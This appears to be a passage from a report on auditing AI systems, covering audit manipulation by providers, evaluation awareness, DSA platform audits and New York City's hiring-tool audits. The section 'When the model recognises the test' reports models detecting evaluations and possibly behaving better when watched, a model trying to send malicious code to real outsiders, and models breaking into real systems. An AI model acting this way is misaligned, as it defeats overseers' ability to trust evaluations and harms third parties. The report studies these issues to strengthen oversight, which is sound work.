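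*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, and deleted the advertisements those searches would find instead of checking all advertisers systematically. The regulators' search results were then falsely reassuring. The motive is less clear in other cases. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and data that Meta had shared with academics contained errors.

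### What the theory says about fairness audits

Computer scientists have worked out how much a dishonest company could manipulate a black-box audit in one simple case, where the system makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups. Most of this work measures fairness by demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' selection rates. New York City's hiring-tool audits instead use the impact ratio, which divides one rate by the other.

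*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that replaces its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers on the cases the auditor has seen, since the auditor could ask again, but it can give different answers on all the others. The paper proves that if the company's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing cases protects the auditor better than choosing them at random. With such a model, the answer on one case reveals nothing about the answer on another. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows which type of model the company uses. In experiments with common types of model, the more flexible ones were harder to audit.

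Random audits still have some value because a random sample measures the model the auditor tested, but it cannot guarantee how a replacement model will behave.

Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap in selection rates could appear after an audit. Suppose the audited tool selects half of the men and half of the women from a pool of 500 each, so there is no gap at first. If the auditor checks 100 applicants, their formula gives a worst-case later gap of 80 percentage points. Checking 400 reduces this to 20 points, and the auditor has to check 500 to rule out any gap.

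The worst case is far-fetched, because most employers would have no use for a tool with an 80-point gap, and people would soon notice it. The formula assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of answers and wants only to make the gap as large as possible. In experiments with two ordinary types of model, the gap grew less than the formula's maximum. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

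A company could also give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that an auditor can't reliably detect this by comparing the answers with those of a competent system if the company knows what the comparison will be, as it would with a public dataset. The company can then always find answers that look both fair and plausible. An auditor who has private cases and knows their correct outcomes does better, because hiding a large gap takes many wrong answers. The auditor still has to decide how many wrong answers are suspicious. An auditor who sets a strict limit may falsely accuse an honest company with a mediocre system, while a loose limit leaves room to hide a gap.

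Garcia Bourrée and colleagues deliberately study a setting close to the worst case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the questions at once and knows they come from an audit. But they assume that the auditor's reference data are sound. This is doubtful in hiring, where past decisions may contain the same bias the auditor is looking for.

Small manipulations are the hardest to catch. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, changing two answers can be enough to hide a gap between the groups that is one percentage point over the limit. If the auditor has independently confirmed the system's real answers in 20 of the cases, and the company does not know which, the paper's formula gives the auditor about a 10% chance of catching two changed answers. A company that was ten points over the limit would have to change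 at least 20 answers, and the auditor would have about a 64% chance of catching it.

The proofs apply only to black-box audits of yes-or-no decisions. They do not cover a chatbot's open-ended answers, or audits in which the auditor can inspect the model's weights or verify which model is running. The 2024 paper presents its result as a reason to give regulators more than black-box access.

### When the model recognises the test

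Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it, and there may be no specific code to find.

Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than those companies' older models.

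A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical tool could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal values. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests may therefore miss cases in which the model recognised one.

Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. But AISI's findings from October 2026 show why auditors cannot ignore test recognition.

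Järviniemi and colleagues put eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether they attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in at most 1%. The later models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, so AISI could not tell whether they were better behaved or just recognised the test more often. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of the investigation because it so often judged the setting to be simulated.

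A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and its actions would not hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model thinks the setting is simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people, and some models make the same mistake in ordinary use.

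An auditor can therefore still take a failed test seriously but should have less confidence in a pass. Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials but may have recognised 240 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the highest plausible failure rate in those conditions rises from 1% to 5%. If it may have recognised all 300, the result sets no limit on that rate, and more trials of the same kind would not help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

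The problem is smaller for some other claims. A simple hiring tool that scores application forms is unlikely to recognise a test on its own. If the auditor wants to know what a language model can do, recognising the test matters only if the model then holds back or cheats.

### Defences and what they cost

The closest equivalent to testing a car on ordinary roads is to test the public service through ordinary accounts, without telling the company when, so that it cannot prepare a special version for the test. The re-checks in Gujarat also came without warning. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that current practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, so some regulators would need new rules to test this way.

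An auditor who uses ordinary accounts sees only what the public sees, and so cannot test internal versions. Testing this way may also breach the company's terms. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company whose licence for a law school prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The two sides removed the clause in last-minute negotiations. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith testing if the auditors follow established practice.

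Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the July exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models broke into real systems. In those tests the models had internet access by mistake, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. An auditor who makes a test of a capable agent hard to tell from real life also has to ensure that the agent cannot harm anyone outside the test.

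An auditor can grade a random sample of real conversations from live traffic and compare the miss rate with that of the audited copy. A difference can reveal that the auditor received a different version of the system or special treatment. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* uses a similar comparison in fairness audits, where the second source need not match the audited service perfectly.

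The comparison needs many cases. If the audited copy misses 0.5% of emergencies and the live assistant misses 1%, the auditor needs about 4,700 graded emergencies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor also has to draw the sample, because the company could otherwise choose conversations that went well.

Searching logs for failures takes less work than grading a large sample, but the search may miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth later, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed.

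Version checks, such as the hashes and proofs described earlier, can show that the auditor tested the model that customers use. They require the company's cooperation, and proofs also take a lot of computing time. They do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the same version is running during the test and in customer use.

Held-back test sets make it harder for a company to tune its system to the test and reduce the risk of contamination. NIST (2026) has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps secret. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. The questions may also leak if the auditor runs them on the company's servers, so the auditor needs a supply of new ones. For the medical assistant, this means paying doctors to write and grade new emergencies for each audit.

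If the company has to answer the auditor's questions itself, the auditor can hide them in a larger set, as Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose. The company answers the whole set and commits to its answers. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor read the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. To hide a gap, the company would have to change many more answers, which increases the chance that the auditor catches it. But this gives the company more questions to answer, and a regulator may have to require it to take part. The auditor also needs some answers that it has confirmed independently.

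None of these measures fully solves the problem of models that recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an attempt by Hua and colleagues (2025) to deal with it. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal numerical values so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor would need white-box access to do this, and the method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone training it to do so.

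## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

Whether the two missed emergencies lead to a safer medical assistant depends on how the auditor reports them, who reads the report, and whether anyone has to respond.

### What a report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know what the company refused to show and where the auditors disagreed. For the medical assistant, the main entries might look like this (the details are invented):

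| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the assistant misses fewer than 0.5% of emergencies that adults in Britain describe in English through the public app. Children's symptoms, drug doses and other languages are out of scope. |
| Version | Version 4.2 in its configuration of 1 March 2027, with the hash of the weights |
| Access | Received: inputs and outputs, the company's test records, two staff interviews. Refused: the live servers, so the auditor could not confirm that the public app runs this version. |
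| Methods | 1,000 new cases, one run each; three emergency doctors graded them by majority |
| Conclusion | The evidence does not support the claim. The assistant missed two cases (0.2%), and the true rate could be as high as 0.63% (95% confidence). |
| Dissent | One doctor did not consider one of the two missed cases an emergency. |
| Recommendation | By 1 June 2027, the head of clinical safety corrects how the assistant handles heart attacks without chest pain. The auditor then retests it with new cases. |
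| Lapse | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the company replaces the model or a rerun after an update gives a different result |

The dissent matters here because, if that doctor is right, the assistant missed only one emergency and the claim passes. The wording of the conclusion matters too, because a reader who saw only the word "failed" might think the auditor had proved the assistant dangerous. With two misses, the auditor cannot rule out a true rate above 0.5%, but has not shown that the rate is that high.

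Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's settings. But if only the company knows that it has replaced the model, it can keep advertising an expired result. The audit contract could require the company to report such changes, and the auditor could publish the current status of every report it has issued.

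### Redactions and corrections

Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The public version can reasonably leave out patients' messages, trade secrets and instructions for getting past a filter. It should still give the scope, the system version, any access the auditor was refused, the number of failures and the conclusion, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell what the auditor found. The auditor should also confirm that the redactions do not make the public version misleading.

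Auditors make mistakes, so the company should see a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. If the company's logs show that the server timed out in one of the two missed cases, and the auditor had decided before the test to exclude time-outs, the auditor should accept this factual correction even though it means the claim now passes. If the company instead argues that "see a doctor tomorrow" was good enough advice, it is asking for a different criterion, and the auditor should refuse.

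The auditor can make it harder for the company to apply improper pressure by sending it only the factual sections of the draft, without the conclusion. The auditor can also require written comments backed by evidence, and list every resulting change in an annex.

### The Gender Shades follow-up

Some of the earliest evidence that a published audit can change products comes from face analysis. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

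In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. The researchers also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
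|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%.

The comparison suggests that publicity works, but it covers only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos may have improved too, but the comparison has no earlier figures for them. The named companies may also have tuned their new versions to a test they knew about.

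Amazon's later results strengthen the case for publicity. Amazon also released an update after the follow-up study named it. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest on gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. *Saving Face* also warns that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that auditors test in public. An auditor who wants wider improvement therefore has to vary the tasks between audits.

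### Which audits lead to change

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues examined a much larger set of audits. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mainly from computing conferences, and added cases from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own reports. They recorded the audits' setting, methods and documented effects, and counted effects generously, including media coverage of a neglected harm.

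They found that only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Academic audits tended to bring the most visible changes when they publicly criticised a named target and journalists, activists or regulators took up the results. Outside academia, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped to reverse the exam grades that an algorithm had set for British school-leavers, and to stop the Home Office from using another algorithm to sort visa applications. The effects of audits by consultancies and commercial law firms were mostly unclear.

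The study does not give a success rate, and its method favours public campaigns. A confidential audit may persuade a company to fix a fault without outsiders hearing about it. Famous audits are also easier to trace than obscure ones, and academic work may take years to have an effect. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that publicity can help than that private audits fail.

Audits can also do harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable when it is not. Requiring audits by law does not necessarily prevent this. CDT notes that New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

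### The EU's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the broadest existing programme of published audits of this kind. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the platforms under these rules and designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audits will therefore cover one of the most widely used AI systems.

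Article 37 of the DSA requires each company on the list to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each obligation. According to the text of Article 37(4) in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a recommended timeframe.

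The company then has a month to adopt an implementation report, in which it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. It publishes both reports and may redact confidential information, but the Commission receives the full text.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Birhane and colleagues classify auditors under Article 37 as internal because they work under contract to the company they audit, even though they are legally independent.

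### Results so far

The first reports came out in late 2024 and the second round a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the opinions that auditors gave on individual obligations:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

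In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, and in the second, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and the share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%.

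KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. Its percentages appear to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the second round included four new services. The fall in negative opinions may therefore partly reflect which services auditors examined and which obligations they reached a conclusion on.

The overall opinions are even harder to compare. X (formerly Twitter) received no negative opinions on individual obligations in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

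Companies had published only some of the third round of Digital Services Act risk reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. This makes the reports easier to compare but does not show that children are safer.

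### How X responded to a critical auditor

In the first round of DSA audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company. EY explained that the investigations might produce significant evidence it had not seen (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

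Holznagel finds no basis in the law for these gaps. Companies may redact sensitive findings from the public version, but this does not allow an auditor to skip the work. The auditors have a point that they cannot honestly offer reasonable assurance if the regulator may hold contrary evidence, but they could still report what they found and explain why their confidence is limited.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did give opinions on matters under investigation. It was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic-risk duties. For instance, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not provide the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, without considering the risks of leaving the posts up.

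X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired a new auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and issued no conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Albert acknowledges that the DSA allows companies to change auditors and that some other EU audit rules require it. X's motive is unproven, but other auditors could see that the most critical firm in the first round had lost its client, just as strict auditors in Gujarat risked losing theirs.

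### Checking documents instead of behaviour

Auditors also let platforms set many of the criteria. Holznagel found that EY's report on Facebook copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY could check whether Facebook met the deadline, but did not judge whether 72 hours was fast enough under the law. Publishing the definition is still useful, because critics can now challenge it.

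The DSA also entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay on once a user had chosen it. EY confirmed that users could easily select and change their feed settings, but did not mention this problem.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain the user is a child. Meta's auditors treated users' stated age as reasonable certainty. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separated children from adults, but gave no method or error rate.

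TikTok's auditors, by contrast, said they lacked the evidence to assess all the changes to its recommender system, the software that chooses what users see. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms passed audits based on claims without published support. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to be vague.

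Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run test accounts that imitate real users. An auditor could create accounts for 15-year-olds and adults with the same interests, use them to watch the same videos, and check whether the children's accounts start to receive advertisements that match those interests. This would test what the platform does instead of what its documents describe. Their study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. But *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on 19 services and also found significant problems in how auditors checked platforms' transparency practices.

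These criticisms are relevant to one of KPMG's most encouraging results, which is that negative opinions on the rules for recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round to zero in the second. According to KPMG, platforms now successfully disclose the main factors their systems use. This is progress on disclosure, but weak evidence about what the systems recommend. In the first round, EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms.

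### Signs that a report is changing nothing

The easiest sign to spot that findings are not being acted on is the same finding recurring every year. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument but cannot make the company change. Companies' own risk reports can stagnate too. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, compared the 2024 and 2025 reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. To make repeated findings obvious, auditors could begin each report with a list of unresolved recommendations and the date they first made each one.

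Another sign is a recommendation that can never be overdue. Albert found that many first-round recommendations on systemic risk were vague requests for clearer policies or better documentation, which a company can meet by writing another document. The recommendation to the medical assistant's company is harder to evade because it specifies a fault, a responsible person and a date, and because the auditor will retest the assistant.

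A report may also have no effect because nobody with power has to read it and respond. The EU partly avoids this problem, since the Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for recurring risks, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). But doing so does not oblige the Commission to act on a particular negative opinion. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but the fine is not evidence that the audits led to enforcement, because the Commission had been investigating those breaches since 2023, before the first audit reports came out.

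In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants that had reason to fear the regulator. Lawmakers could create similar pressure by requiring an AI regulator to respond to every negative audit opinion within, say, 90 days, by either ordering a correction or publishing its reasons for not ordering one.

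## New York City's hiring-tool audits as a worked case

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Two research teams have since collected the audits that employers published, and state auditors have reviewed the city's enforcement of the law. Few other mandatory AI audit regimes have produced as much evidence about their results.

### What the law requires

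New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

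The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. In one example from the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the law applies because recruiters choose ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit". If an employer instead gives the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's, the law does not apply, even though the score may still decide who gets an interview.

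The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. The department confirms in its 2023 FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The department's rule includes an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

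### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. One of the department's model audits contains 23 ratios for a single tool.

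The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline under which agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly at the threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it.

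Ratios for small groups can change a lot by chance. In the department's model audit, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, but there are only 17 of them, and one more success would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but the smallest groups often get no ratio.

### When the applicant's sex is unknown

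Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. Suppose the tool also assessed 40 applicants of unknown sex, 10 of whom advanced. The women's ratio then depends on who those 40 people were:

| Assumption about the 40 applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
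| Left out, as the rule requires | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All men | 60 of 140 (43%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.93 |
| Half men and half women, with 5 of each advancing | 55 of 120 (46%) | 45 of 120 (38%) | 0.82 |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 140 (36%) | 0.71 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 30 women | 60 of 110 (55%) | 40 of 130 (31%) | 0.56 |

If instead the 10 who advanced were women and the other 30 were men, women would have the higher selection rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.85. The published figure of 0.80 is therefore consistent with either a large disadvantage for women or a modest advantage.

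A reader of the published summary could not work out most of this table, because the employer has to disclose that there were 40 such applicants but not that 10 of them advanced. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) estimated the uncertainty without that number. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, then calculated the group's ratio if none of them had advanced and if all of them had. In this example, the women's ratio could be from 0.57 to 1.14.

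Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Depending on which groups those applicants belonged to, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that these applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, so they do not measure how many ratios below 0.8 went unseen because of missing data. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data.

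### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Between July 2023 and November 2024, they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites and other researchers' lists. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool used for one type of job. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The team had to leave out one report that disappeared before they had finished checking its data.

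Besides the missing data, the team found three problems with the figures. One is that a vendor may pool records from many employers, and an employer may use the resulting audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer has 200 applicants and an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. If the vendor pools these records with those of 10,000 applicants elsewhere, whose ratio is 0.95, the pooled ratio will be about 0.94. The employer could publish that figure without disclosing its own, much lower ratio.

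Pooling may also explain why different employers published identical results. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on HireVue tools probably draw on the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits in which they found duplicates. The law allows employers to share an audit, but readers could not tell when employers had done so.

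Another problem is "test data", which an auditor may use when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The department has set no standards for such data, although the summary must explain their source. About 16% of the reports used them. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which carry no information about how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

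The third problem is that when a tool scores applicants, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely interview exactly the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33.

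Even with these weaknesses, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex. An audit with 23 ratios, some for very small groups, is quite likely to contain a low one by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

Some companies nevertheless made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

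### Employers that published nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. The gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because the law does not cover all such software.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure compliance directly. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched, as job applicants would, for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They found audit reports from 18 of the employers and notices from 13.

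The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than jobs in shops or warehouses. It also included employers from the team's earlier search for audits, which probably made compliance look more common than it was. On the other hand, 124 of the employers had no job openings in the city at the time, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants because they did not apply for the jobs.

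Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may have reasonably concluded that its tool is exempt, or may have sent its notices by email, all of which would be lawful. But it may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, or have decided not to publish the audit it paid for. The audit could also be on the employer's website but hard to find.

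An outsider cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or is not covered by it without knowing how much weight the employer gives the tool, which the employer does not have to disclose. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study therefore gives a minimum number of employers that complied, but no rate of violations.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine for a year of violations at $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped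 using the tool.

This may help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. That figure counts individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues' 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio, so the two are not directly comparable. Neither sample can show how tools whose audits were not published perform.

### How the city enforced the law

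In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe its findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

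The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. To find out why, the state auditors called 311, the city's number for information and complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially since applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

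The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

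The 17 violations were only potential ones, and the department might have had good answers to some of them. But 17 to one is still a large difference between two reviews of the same companies. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published nothing, where more serious violations may be harder to find.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, track annual audits, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors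 had identified.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint. The statute does not mention complaints, which supports the state auditors' view, but it does not expressly allow inspections of employers' tools.

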